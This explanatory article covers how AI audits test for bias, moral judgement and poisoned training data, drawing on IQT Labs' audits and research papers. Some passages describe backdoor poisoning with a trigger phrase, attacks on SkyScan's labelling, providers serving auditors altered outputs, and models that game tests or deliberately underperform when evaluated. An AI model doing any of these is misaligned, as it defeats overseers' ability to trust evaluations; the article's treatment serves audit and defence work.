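# Auditing AI systems for bias, moral judgement and poisoned training data: how the tests are done and the findings published

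## What an AI audit is and what these audits test

In an AI audit, an auditor sets a standard for what a particular AI system ought to do, gathers evidence about what it does, and reports the difference to people who can act on it. The auditee is the organisation whose system the auditor examines. Auditors have examined hiring software, criminal-risk scores, face recognition, search engines and the large language models that power chatbots. Many audits test whether a system treats demographic groups differently. Some newer ones test how language models respond to moral dilemmas, and others look for the effects of training data that somebody has tampered with.

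People in the field use the word "audit" loosely. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with the work of journalists, law firms, regulators, consultancies and campaign groups. It defines an audit as an assessment of a concrete target, by someone other than the engineers who built it, against expectations clear enough to measure, with the aim of holding somebody to account. This excludes papers that train a toy model and measure its fairness, because they have no real target, and abstract studies of fairness that don't inform a judgement about any deployed product. Even among the audits of products and models that met the definition, only 14% of abstracts used the word "accountability", while 32.5% used some form of "bias". Word counts in abstracts are crude evidence, but they suggest that many authors care more about the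 measurement than about what happens afterwards.

A benchmark is often part of an audit but does not amount to one by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a benchmark as a standardised test that compares systems on a fixed set of tasks. It need not be designed with a particular use in mind, and its scores are too high if the test questions were in the training data. In red-teaming, people deliberately attack a system to find inputs that make it misbehave. One success is enough for a red team, whereas an auditor generally has to say how often a failure occurs and which standard it breaches. An impact assessment is largely a forecast of whom a system could affect and how badly. The organisation that plans to use the system usually writes it, often before launch. These categories overlap, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts algorithmic risk assessment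 as one of five types of audit.

### From housing tests to algorithms

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the audit method to the 1970s, when government economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination in housing. Social scientists later applied the idea to the job market. They write two equivalent résumés, toss a coin to decide which carries the name Emily and which Lakisha, send them to real employers and compare the responses. Because the names are assigned at random, a consistent gap in responses shows the effect of the name. The design is deliberately simple because the results often end up in court, where, Sandvig and colleagues write, "even a lawyer or judge can understand them". The studies also break an ordinary rule of research ethics, since the employers never consent and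 waste time on applicants who do not exist. Scholars have tolerated this because the evidence matters so much. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) adds that the early studies often involved collaboration with communities, a practice that some scholars say later researchers partly lost.

By the early 2010s, researchers were applying the technique to software. In 2013, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney compared the ads Google showed beside different personal names. The ads were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when the name sounded Black, according to course slides from Penn HCI.

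A year later, Sandvig and colleagues set out a research agenda for this kind of work. Their first example was SABRE, American Airlines' flight-booking system, which travel agents across the United States used. American had arranged the listings to favour its own flights, and its president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this was why it had built the system. In 1984 regulators ordered the owners of such systems to disclose how they ranked flights. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would work for a modern platform, because the harm may appear only when the code runs on a particular set of data, even though no engineer has written an instruction to "discriminate if the applicant is not white". They concluded that researchers should feed a system inputs and observe the outputs, much as the housing testers had done.

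"Auditing Algorithms" (2014) compares five ways of auditing: reading the code, surveying users, querying a platform automatically, creating fake accounts, and recruiting many human testers. It prefers the last, partly because US computer-misuse law made scripted access risky. It also points out that an audit of a search engine accuses a single company, which can fight back, whereas earlier housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords without focusing on any one of them.

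In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed that companies audit their own AI systems. All but one of the nine authors listed a Google affiliation. They argued that outside auditors usually examine a system after launch, when it may already have hurt people, and can see only its outputs. They had in mind studies such as *Gender Shades*, which found large gaps in the accuracy of face-analysis software. Under their proposal, a dedicated team of employees would do the work, which they called "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". The team would examine a product throughout its development, check it against the company's declared principles, and produce a document at each stage.

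Legislators have since made some audits compulsory, such as those of automated hiring tools under New York City's Local Law 144. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a broader kind of audit, in which outside auditors use non-public information to examine both the most capable models and the companies that build them.

### Who carries out the audit

In an internal audit, a company's own employees, separate from the engineers, test its AI system. For example, a phone maker might be about to release a camera that takes the picture when everybody smiles. Before launch, the audit team tests whether the camera recognises smiles equally well on dark and light skin, and advises the company to fix or drop the feature. The team can see everything, but it reports to the people whose product it is judging.

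In a commissioned audit, the organisation being audited hires outside auditors. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to examine one of its tools. According to Birhane and colleagues, HireVue defined the audit's scope. Critics later accused the company of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis, and HireVue did not announce that it would stop analysing applicants' faces until a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

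An uninvited audit is one that the audited organisation did not request. In 2016, for example, journalists at ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. Birhane and colleagues treat that investigation as the model for much of the auditing that followed, and they judged journalists' audits the most consequential of any group's they reviewed. One such audit led to the abolition of a liver-allocation algorithm that had favoured rich, urban patients. They could establish little about the effects of consultancies' audits, but consultancies publish little, so the comparison favours auditors who publish their work.

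The labels for these arrangements conflict. Birhane and colleagues call anyone with a contract with the auditee an internal auditor, which makes ORCAA's work at HireVue internal. *Addressing the regulatory gap* would class the same job as a second-party audit. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) reserves "second-party" for other teams in the same organisation, related organisations and customers, so an outside consultancy counts as a third party. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would call a hired consultant a "third party" but not "external", because the auditee pays.

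An audit is independent, or third-party, if the people who carry it out neither built the system nor deploy it. The audits by ORCAA and ProPublica both meet this definition. Readers of ORCAA's findings still need to know that HireVue commissioned the audit and set its limits, which the word "independent" doesn't tell them.

### What the auditor can see

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. A computer sets these weights during training, rather than engineers choosing them by hand. It shows the model examples, measures the error in the model's output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. For a language model, the examples are mostly pieces of text, and the task is to predict what comes next. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months, according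 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to fit a model to a particular job, such as reading X-rays, or to make it polite and helpful, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. After training, ordinary users do not change the weights. They give the model a prompt, which is the text or other input it responds to.

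An AI product usually contains more than the model. ChatGPT, for instance, adds a chat interface, web search and filters that block some inputs and outputs. If ChatGPT declines to answer a question, an outside tester may not be able to tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter.

How much an auditor can learn depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and the model's internal activity as it processes an input, and can fine-tune a copy to look for dormant behaviour. Grey-box access falls between the two. The auditor might see, for example, the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word.

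*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the least an auditor should accept, since it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the compatible argument that this minimum is rarely enough. An auditor cannot try every possible input, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thought of. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while relying on biased reasoning that the test does not detect.

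Papers differ on whether white-box access includes training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes it. Casper and colleagues place it in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, together with source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor who reports "white-box access" therefore may or may not have seen the training data, which is one of the most important things to know about an audit that looks for tampered data.

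### Three objects of testing

In an audit, bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats demographic groups or in how well it works for them. Suppose a screening tool gives the same résumé 7 out of 10 under the name Emily and 6 under the name Lakisha. One pair proves little because many language models give slightly different answers from one run to the next, but a gap that persists over a thousand pairs is evidence of bias. The auditor doesn't need to know what score the applicant deserved, because the finding depends on the difference between the scores. Someone still has to judge which groups to compare, on which outcome, and how large a gap is too large.

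A moral dilemma is a case in which moral considerations conflict, so that every option gives up something of value. For example, a patient who carries the gene for a fatal inherited disease might forbid his doctor to tell his sister, who is planning to have a child. Thoughtful people disagree about whether the doctor should tell her anyway, so an auditor who puts the case to a language model has no agreed answer to mark the reply against. The auditor can still test whether the model gives the same answer when the wording changes, whether it mentions both the patient's confidentiality and the sister's interests, and how its choices compare with those of some group of people. Some replies would also be wrong by almost any standard, such as advising the doctor to sell the test result.

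Poisoned data is training data or reference data (documents that a system looks up while answering) that somebody has altered or planted to change what the system learns or says. It can create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a particular word, phrase, pattern or topic, called the trigger, is present.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built a harmless backdoor into language models. Each poisoned document contained up to a thousand characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. Models trained on enough of these documents wrote normally until the trigger appeared in a prompt, and then produced gibberish. Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally if testers never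 type the trigger.

Unlike the doctor's dilemma, the question of whether someone poisoned the training data has a true answer. Souly and colleagues knew it because they had planted the documents. An auditor who receives a finished model often has neither the training data nor any idea what the trigger might be. Even with the data, the search would be hard, because in the largest model of that experiment the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. A phrase that reliably turns sensible answers into nonsense gives strong grounds for suspicion, though odd behaviour can also have innocent causes. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the inputs the auditor tried did not set anything off.

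### Two questions about ethics

The term "ethics audit" can mean an examination of whether an organisation's use of a system is acceptable, or of how the system responds to moral questions. People often confuse the two.

An employer can treat people unfairly by relying on a résumé filter, even though the filter makes no moral judgements. Raji and colleagues describe this sort of problem by comparing an AI system to a power plant that generates electricity without interruption but pollutes the river. Engineers can find it reliable even though it fails to meet the ethical expectations its owner has announced. Sandvig and colleagues give a case in which nobody broke the law or meant harm. In 2012 some YouTube uploaders discovered that they could draw viewers by marking their videos as replies to popular ones and showing their cleavage in the preview image. The recommendation software could then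 lead people from political news to these videos. Sandvig and colleagues thought this deserved scrutiny, but admitted that nobody had studied its effects. An auditor could investigate it without asking the software any moral questions.

Conversely, how well a model answers moral dilemmas reveals little about whether it is being used ethically. A chatbot may discuss privacy carefully inside a product that secretly records its customers, while a model that handles dilemmas crudely may do no harm sorting invoices. Both questions matter when a model is used to give moral advice. A hospital that let a chatbot advise the doctor about the patient's sister would need to know how the model handles such cases and whether a chatbot should be advising the doctor at all.

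## Planning an audit: use, standard, access and independence

Before testing that hospital's chatbot, an auditor must settle what the hospital uses it for, whom its advice affects, what standard it should meet and what result would count as a failure. The auditor must also establish how much of the system they may see and who is paying for the audit. The answers largely determine what the audit can find.

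IQT Labs has publicly explained how it made many of these decisions for three audits. The lab is part of IQT, which *A Practitioner's Perspective* (Chadda, 2023) describes as an independent not-for-profit that connects investors, start-ups and government. Between June 2021 and January 2023, the lab audited FakeFinder, a tool that predicts whether a video was faked with AI; RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019; and SkyScan, which photographs aircraft and labels the pictures automatically. Each audit covered ethics, bias, security and user experience.

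### The use and the people affected

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what harm the errors would do. Two detectors may be equally accurate but harm different people, because one misses fakes and the other raises false alarms. In *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI*, Brennen therefore advises auditors to examine a particular use of a model. For FakeFinder, she and her colleague Ryan Ashley imagined an intelligence analyst sorting through found videos. The analyst might rely on a fake that the tool missed, or a person might come under suspicion because the tool flagged a genuine video of them.

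Thinking about that analyst led the auditors to a problem that an accuracy score could easily have hidden. *AI Assurance*, Brennen and Ashley's series of posts on the audit, reports that FakeFinder combines six detectors, five of which were the top performers in a competition Facebook launched in 2019. Brennen and Ashley believe that every fake in the competition's training videos was a face swap, which puts one person's face on another person's body. Facebook had not told the competitors this, and nothing in FakeFinder's documentation or on its screen mentioned it. An analyst would naturally assume that a clean result also ruled out kinds of fakery the detectors had not been trained on.

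RoBERTa had no user interface and no set purpose, so the audit team had to invent a use for it, which was to list everyone named in a set of documents for an analyst. This was enough for a bias test, but the ethics part went badly. Brennen told Fischer in *Interrogating RoBERTa* that it was "like trying to evaluate the ethical implications of a hammer", and she expected the team to audit only complete tools afterwards. An auditor can still test a model on its own, but the findings hold for the assumed use and may not apply to another.

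Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2023) offers a more systematic way to describe a use. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, commissioned the checklist, but it does not represent the Board's official position. The auditor draws a map that separates the model, the technology around it, and the whole process up to the decision and what people do with it. In the hospital, these would be the language model, the chatbot with its document search, and the consultation in which the doctor reads the advice and decides whether to follow it. The auditor then identifies which categories of people the system affects, what the short-term and long-term consequences are for them, and whether anyone has collected their views. Galdon Clavell concedes that an audit starts from an existing system and so does not raise the question of whether it should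 exist. One item on her list comes close, because it has the auditor check whether the developer compared the AI with other options in terms of people's rights.

Brennen and Ashley worked out who could be harmed by using an ethical matrix, a structured exercise described earlier by Cathy O'Neil and Hanna Gunn. People without training in ethics can carry it out. The matrix is a table with columns for autonomy, well-being and justice, and a row for each group the tool might affect. The auditor has to fill in every cell, including those nobody would otherwise have thought about. For example, if a detector calls genuine videos of people of one race fake more often than those of other races, that is a justice concern for people who appear in uploaded videos.

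The auditors' first matrix had six rows: FakeFinder's developers, the builders of the detectors, future users, people in the training videos, people in uploaded videos, and Facebook. They interviewed the developers to help fill it in, then marked the main concerns in red and lesser ones in yellow. Next they showed it to a lawyer, a disinformation expert, an AI policy specialist and a media ethicist, none of them connected to FakeFinder, and asked what was missing. They used these conversations to make a second matrix, which concentrated on false positives and false negatives and added rows for media consumers and video producers.

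The exercise revealed two main risks. Users could not tell what criteria FakeFinder applied, and the tool might treat racial groups or the sexes differently. Brennen and Ashley recommended a clearer interface, and advised any organisation adopting the tool to decide in advance how confident a prediction must be before anyone acts on it. They tested separately for the possible bias. The matrix includes only what the people filling it in think of, and all the outside reviewers were professionals. People who had been wrongly accused of faking a video might have filled in some cells differently. For RoBERTa, the team also searched a public database of AI incidents for past failures of language models, according to Brennen in *IQT Labs releases audit report of RoBERTa*.

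### Choosing a standard

The standard can be a law, a published framework or the developer's own specification. IQT Labs chose a framework that the US intelligence community had published in June 2020, which consists largely of questions. Brennen and Ashley could not answer them all in three months, so they chose the sections covering purpose and risk, human judgement and accountability, bias, and testing. One question, quoted in the cybersecurity post in IQT Labs' *AI Assurance* series, is whether anybody had tested the AI for security threats at every level of its software. Such a question gives the auditor something to check but no criterion for passing. Brennen points out that the framework doesn't specify how to test a model for bias or when a bias is serious enough to report.

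The team asked BNH.AI, a law firm that specialises in AI, for a threshold. Its lawyers proposed the four-fifths rule, under which the impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by another's) should not fall below 0.8. There was no precedent for a face-swap detector, and the rule, borrowed from employment, is an awkward fit. In hiring, a low ratio suggests that a group is losing out because selection is a benefit, whereas a deepfake detector selects videos as suspect. A floor of 0.8 can catch a detector that overlooks fakes of Black people, but a detector that flagged a group six times as often as White people would easily pass.

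A statute gives the auditor a firmer standard. Galdon Clavell ties most of her questions to articles of the EU's data protection law. Under its accuracy principle, for instance, the auditor looks for evidence that the developer knows the system's false positive and false negative rates. Her method also tests the system's outputs, because a developer can have all the right documents and still have an unfair system.

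Moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer to serve as a standard. If the developer has published a specification that requires the model to set out both sides of a contested question, the auditor can at least check whether it does so, but the company is then judged by a standard it wrote itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that developers' safety frameworks often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and describe their safeguards vaguely. It recommends that auditors check a company's claims, also apply regulations and industry practice, and be free to choose their own measures and criteria for success.

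### From a suspicion to a test

Brennen and Ashley had reason to suspect bias because researchers at Facebook had reported in April 2021 that the five winning detectors performed worse on some groups, such as people with darker skin. Brennen and Ashley describe how BNH.AI tested two of FakeFinder's six detectors, Selimsef and NTech. The testing team labelled the people in a small set of videos by hand as East Asian, Black, South Asian or White, and as women or men. The team judged by appearance, so some labels might have been wrong.

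BNH.AI then calculated impact ratios, compared the detectors' accuracy and errors for each group, and ran t-tests, which check whether a gap between two groups' average scores is larger than chance would usually produce. Each detector's impact ratio fell below 0.8 in only one comparison, between South Asian and White faces, and the auditors suspected that they had too few South Asian examples.

The errors were much less even. A false positive, for a deepfake detector, is a genuine video that it calls fake, so the false positive rate for a group $g$ is

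$$\text{FPR}_g = \frac{\text{genuine videos of group } g \text{ flagged as fake}}{\text{all genuine videos of group } g}$$

For NTech, the rate for East Asian faces was 644% of the rate for White faces. If the detector wrongly flagged one in a hundred genuine videos of White people, it would wrongly flag six or seven in a hundred of East Asian people. The ratio alone doesn't show how common these mistakes were, and in a small sample a handful of videos can change it substantially. It also covers only one detector, while FakeFinder shows the predictions of all six, which might dilute the bias of any one. The auditors recommended testing the other four.

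The t-tests compared scores on fake videos, so they could not show whether the detector treated people in genuine videos unfairly. If the plan had called only for impact ratios and t-tests, the audit would have missed the sixfold gap.

The RoBERTa audit shows why it helps to set hypotheses in advance. The team took 13 English-language novels, including *The Great Gatsby*, replaced the characters' names with names common in other languages, and measured how well the model picked out the new names. They expected bias, but RoBERTa did well with nearly every language, which Ricardo Calix, one of the data scientists, admitted "caused frustration". After more than a dozen languages, they tried Saisiyat, a language of northern Taiwan, and performance finally dropped.

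An auditor who runs many tests will often find something by chance. Suppose an auditor tests 20 languages, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the model has no bias and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The Saisiyat result is more believable than that calculation suggests, because the team followed it up. RoBERTa seemed to recognise names by typical fragments. It spotted Sofía more reliably when the team changed the name to "Sofíason", while adding Saisiyat letters had the opposite effect. The follow-up supports the explanation but doesn't show how many of the world's 7,000 or so other languages cause the same problem.

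*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends pre-registration, in which the auditor writes down the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. A plan for the RoBERTa test could have listed the languages, the number of names in each, and the drop in performance that would count as bias. For moral dilemmas, the plan would list the cases, the alternative wordings and the number of repetitions. For planted behaviour, it would list the triggers to try and the point at which to stop searching. The auditor can still investigate an unexpected result, but should report it as unplanned and test it again on new material.

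### The team, and SkyScan's ten attacks

Brennen, a designer, and Ashley, a software engineer who specialises in security, carried out the FakeFinder audit with help from the lawyers. For the RoBERTa audit, they added two data scientists, an engineer experienced in quality assurance and an expert in data visualisation. Brennen argues for mixed teams on the grounds that data scientists tend to like AI models and that people with similar backgrounds may agree too quickly that a model is fine. Her teams began each audit by assuming that the tool was full of vulnerabilities and could hurt people. This makes the search thorough, but Calix's frustration suggests that it can also make auditors reluctant to accept favourable results.

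The SkyScan audit is the strongest example of why auditors need mixed skills. SkyScan photographs aircraft and uses the radio signals they broadcast to label each picture automatically. Engineers can then use the labelled pictures to train a model that recognises types of aircraft. In *IQT Labs releases audit report of SkyScan*, Ashley, Brennen and colleagues examined the security of the hardware and software, the ethics of automatic labelling, and whether an unbalanced collection of pictures could bias any model trained on it.

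The team designed and carried out ten attacks to judge how serious the security risks were. Some faked the GPS signals or aircraft broadcasts that SkyScan relies on. Others tried to make a model misclassify a picture, or poisoned the data. For an attack they called "model-in-the-middle", they adapted an old trick in which an intruder secretly sits between two parties that think they are communicating directly. SkyScan takes its labels from radio signals, so a false broadcast could attach the wrong label to a photograph, and a model might later learn from it. Brennen credits a team member's hardware expertise with making attacks such as the GPS one possible, and a group of only data scientists might never have thought of them. Attacks of this kind can show that somebody could poison the data, but finding out whether somebody already has requires inspecting the data or the finished model.

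Attackers may also have easier routes than poisoning. In the RoBERTa audit, the team found a flaw in a popular program for working with models. In some circumstances, the flaw let them view or change files that should have been hidden. A plan that covers only the model would miss such a flaw. The plan should also cover more than security. IQT Labs and BNH.AI had collected 169 AI failures reported in the news between 1988 and 2021, and 95% were unintentional. The true share of deliberate failures may be higher, because successful attackers have good reasons to stay out of the news.

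### What each level of access supports

A matched-input bias test needs only black-box access, because it compares outputs. To learn whether a system has treated real applicants unequally, the auditor needs records of its decisions and of the applicants' demographic groups. Finding the cause usually requires even more information. Casper and colleagues give the example of a system whose human trainers were an unrepresentative group, which the auditor would learn only from the developer's account of its methods.

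Black-box access is also enough to record a model's answers to moral dilemmas. It is a poor way to find out why the model gave them, because language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match the process that produced them. If an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its moral advice to the user's politics, black-box access lets them collect examples and look for a pattern. Casper and colleagues suggest that an auditor with white-box access could train a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether the user had said they were liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, this is stronger evidence that the model won't tailor its advice to the user's politics. But a classifier can also fail because it is too crude, and they acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

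Auditing for poisoned data requires the most access, because a black-box search can easily miss a backdoor. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failure, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.3%. But that bound doesn't apply to prompts containing a trigger phrase that ordinary users never type. White-box access allows more powerful searches. For example, the auditor can disturb the model's internal activity directly, which can reveal some failures more easily than trying one prompt after another. Even so, nobody yet understands a large model's internal workings thoroughly enough to rule out every failure.

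To investigate the poisoning itself, the auditor needs the training data, and a sample may not be enough. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents in their experiment, and a random 1% of the training documents would probably include only two or three of them. Galdon Clavell's checklist covers whether the developer has a policy of keeping a sample of training data for auditors. If nobody kept any training data, this part of the audit is impossible.

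*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box testing on the grounds that it works the same way whatever is inside the system, carries less risk of exposing a company's secrets, and gives results that reflect how the system would behave in practice. The results reflect real behaviour only if the auditor receives the same service as everyone else. As *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) points out, a dishonest provider can send an auditor answers that differ from the model's true output.

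Developers often object that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can run almost any test on a model without being able to copy it. The developer could let the auditor submit programs remotely, perhaps after trying them on a mock model, or work in a secure room on its premises. They compare on-site access to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 300 or more inspectors visit nuclear sites. When they wrote in 2024, building remote systems that were both secure and flexible was still an unsolved research problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports a trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which secure hardware protected both the model and the tests, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

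*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which express how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether favourable or not.

| Level | Time and access | What it may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, plus some internal documents | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and actual practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
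| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, part of the training data, interviews with staff | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access, training data, continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

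The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026 the paper described the first level as achievable, the second as possible within months given investment, and the top two as not yet feasible. The scale is meant for companies that build the most capable models, so an auditor of a résumé filter would find much of it excessive. It is still useful for checking whether a conclusion is too strong for the access the auditor had. At level 1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, and a typical finding would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of a certain danger. A level 1 auditor who declared a model free of poisoned data would be making a claim that even a level 3 audit could not easily support.

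### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Two of the three IQT Labs audits were not independent. Brennen and Ashley's colleagues built FakeFinder by adding an interface and supporting software to detectors that came from elsewhere. IQT Labs also built SkyScan. Only RoBERTa was built entirely outside the lab. The lab was open about this and called its work on FakeFinder an internal audit. BNH.AI's lawyers brought an outside view to the bias tests, but IQT Labs was their client.

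The connection had advantages. The auditors could interview the developers freely, and Andrew Burt, a founder of BNH.AI, said that IQT Labs embraced every piece of feedback, whereas clients often resist it. The lab also published embarrassing results, including the sixfold gap and a bug that could have let a stranger take over the whole system. This is good evidence of candour, but FakeFinder was a free prototype, so the lab had no sales to lose. A company about to launch a profitable product would find it much harder to publish the same results.

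Outside auditors can still have conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that an auditor's fee should never depend on the findings, but that a fixed fee is not enough because the auditor may want another contract. Even an unpaid evaluator may need the company's goodwill to get access to its next model. If companies choose among competing auditors, they can favour lenient ones, and the paper blames such arrangements for "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

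The paper proposes several safeguards. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and people who move between the company and the auditing firm should wait before working on the company's audits. The firm should keep consulting separate from auditing and should not depend heavily on one client. Accountants elsewhere often consider it risky for one client to provide 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but according to the paper, this threshold probably wouldn't work where there are so few clients. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and disclosing conflicts of interest would let readers judge for themselves.

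Applying these rules strictly could leave too few qualified auditors, because few people understand the most capable models well and many of them own shares in the companies that build them. As a compromise, the paper would let a recent employee do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor who has no such ties. This seems reasonable if the lead auditor knows enough to challenge that person's work.

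A different payer might help more. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or businesses that use the models in high-stakes work. It presents insurers as a promising option because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But insurers are concerned with losses they have to cover, and an unfair hiring tool may harm thousands of applicants who never learn of it and never sue. A regulator's fund therefore looks better for bias audits. The paper endorses none of these options because there is little evidence about how well they work. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably benefit from a larger market for audits.

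### Checking that the tested system is the deployed one

The findings from an audit of one version may not apply to the next. If the auditor can inspect the files, the simplest way to check for changes is to compare version records. Galdon Clavell's checklist includes a name, version number and creation date, a history of changes with the training settings for each version, and a digital signature covering the entire package. The signature lets the auditor detect whether anyone has altered a file since the developer signed the package.

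With a remote service, the auditor sees only the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a statistical check for this situation. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and measures how alike they are. One simple measure of likeness, $k$, counts the positions at which two answers have the same word or word fragment. The test then calculates

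$$\text{distance} = \bar{k}(\text{copy, copy}) + \bar{k}(\text{service, service}) - 2\,\bar{k}(\text{copy, service})$$

where each $\bar{k}$ is the average likeness of pairs of answers to the same prompt. If both sources run the same model in the same way, answers from different sources are about as alike as answers from one source, and the distance is close to zero. To see whether a larger value could be luck, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two piles many times and recalculate.

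In simulations with about 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected 77% of altered models. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar, and 11 of the services differed from the weights Meta had released. At a 5% false alarm rate, false alarms would explain only one or two of these. An auditor without a trusted copy of the model can save a service's answers at the start of an audit and compare them with later ones to see whether the service has changed.

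A difference does not prove that the provider swapped the model. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, studied services that write and edit software, whose providers may legitimately change the instructions given to the model or switch its step-by-step reasoning on or off. They tried six existing checks on an honest service running Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model. Three of them, including the test by Gao and colleagues, wrongly indicated a swap every time the service switched reasoning off. Longer audits made false alarms more common. Lu and colleagues propose listing the permitted configurations first, collecting sample behaviour from each, and rejecting the provider's claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. With their own measurements, this method cut false alarms from 68.6% to 1.4%.

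More importantly for an auditor of bias or moral judgement, they also found that some permitted changes of settings altered the service's behaviour more than certain changes to the model did. An auditor of a hospital's chatbot therefore has to record its instructions, filters and document sources as well as confirm that it runs the right model, and repeat the tests if any of those instructions, filters or sources change.

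Auditors can also check the official results against samples from live use. Galdon Clavell suggests interviewing users, asking them to donate their data, or creating fake profiles, and comparing the results with what the developer reported. An auditor can repeat part of the test without warning from an ordinary customer account. If the chatbot mentions the sister's interests when the auditor uses the official channel but ignores them on the hospital's own terminals, the official results don't describe the product the hospital is using.

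Even when the developer has given the auditor the right system, it may behave differently under test than in real use. It may have learned the answers to well-known test questions, or it may exploit flaws in the scoring or deliberately perform below its ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* advises auditors to make test conditions resemble real use, and asks companies to promise not to view, keep or train on the test questions without permission. Auditors can also plant distinctive marker text among their questions. If a later model can reproduce that text, the developer has probably trained on the test, and the auditor needs a new test.

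## Measuring bias from records of decisions

An auditor can use records of a system's past decisions to check how it treated real people. The system made those decisions before the audit, so the audit can't have changed them, whereas a system may behave differently when somebody tests it. For a hiring tool, the ideal log has one row per application, giving the job, the date, the tool's version, the score, the outcome and the applicant's demographic group, though the group is often missing.

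The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires audits under the city's hiring law to use data from employers' real use of a tool. An employer may rely on an audit that used test data only if there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

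$$\text{impact ratio of group } g = \frac{\text{selection rate of } g}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

In an example from the city's rule, a tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.98.

Some tools only score applicants and leave the cutoff to the employer. For these, the city replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group scoring above the median of the whole sample. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median unrealistic because employers set their own cutoffs. For example, if a tool scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and 50 from each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them come from group A, the selection rates are 16% and 4%, and the ratio is 0.25. An auditor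 who knows the employer's cutoff should use it, and otherwise should calculate the ratio at several cutoffs.

Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group that is less than 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, which is a disadvantage to that group whether or not anyone intended it. The rule comes from guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if something else explains it, such as a recruitment drive that attracted an unusual mix of female candidates.

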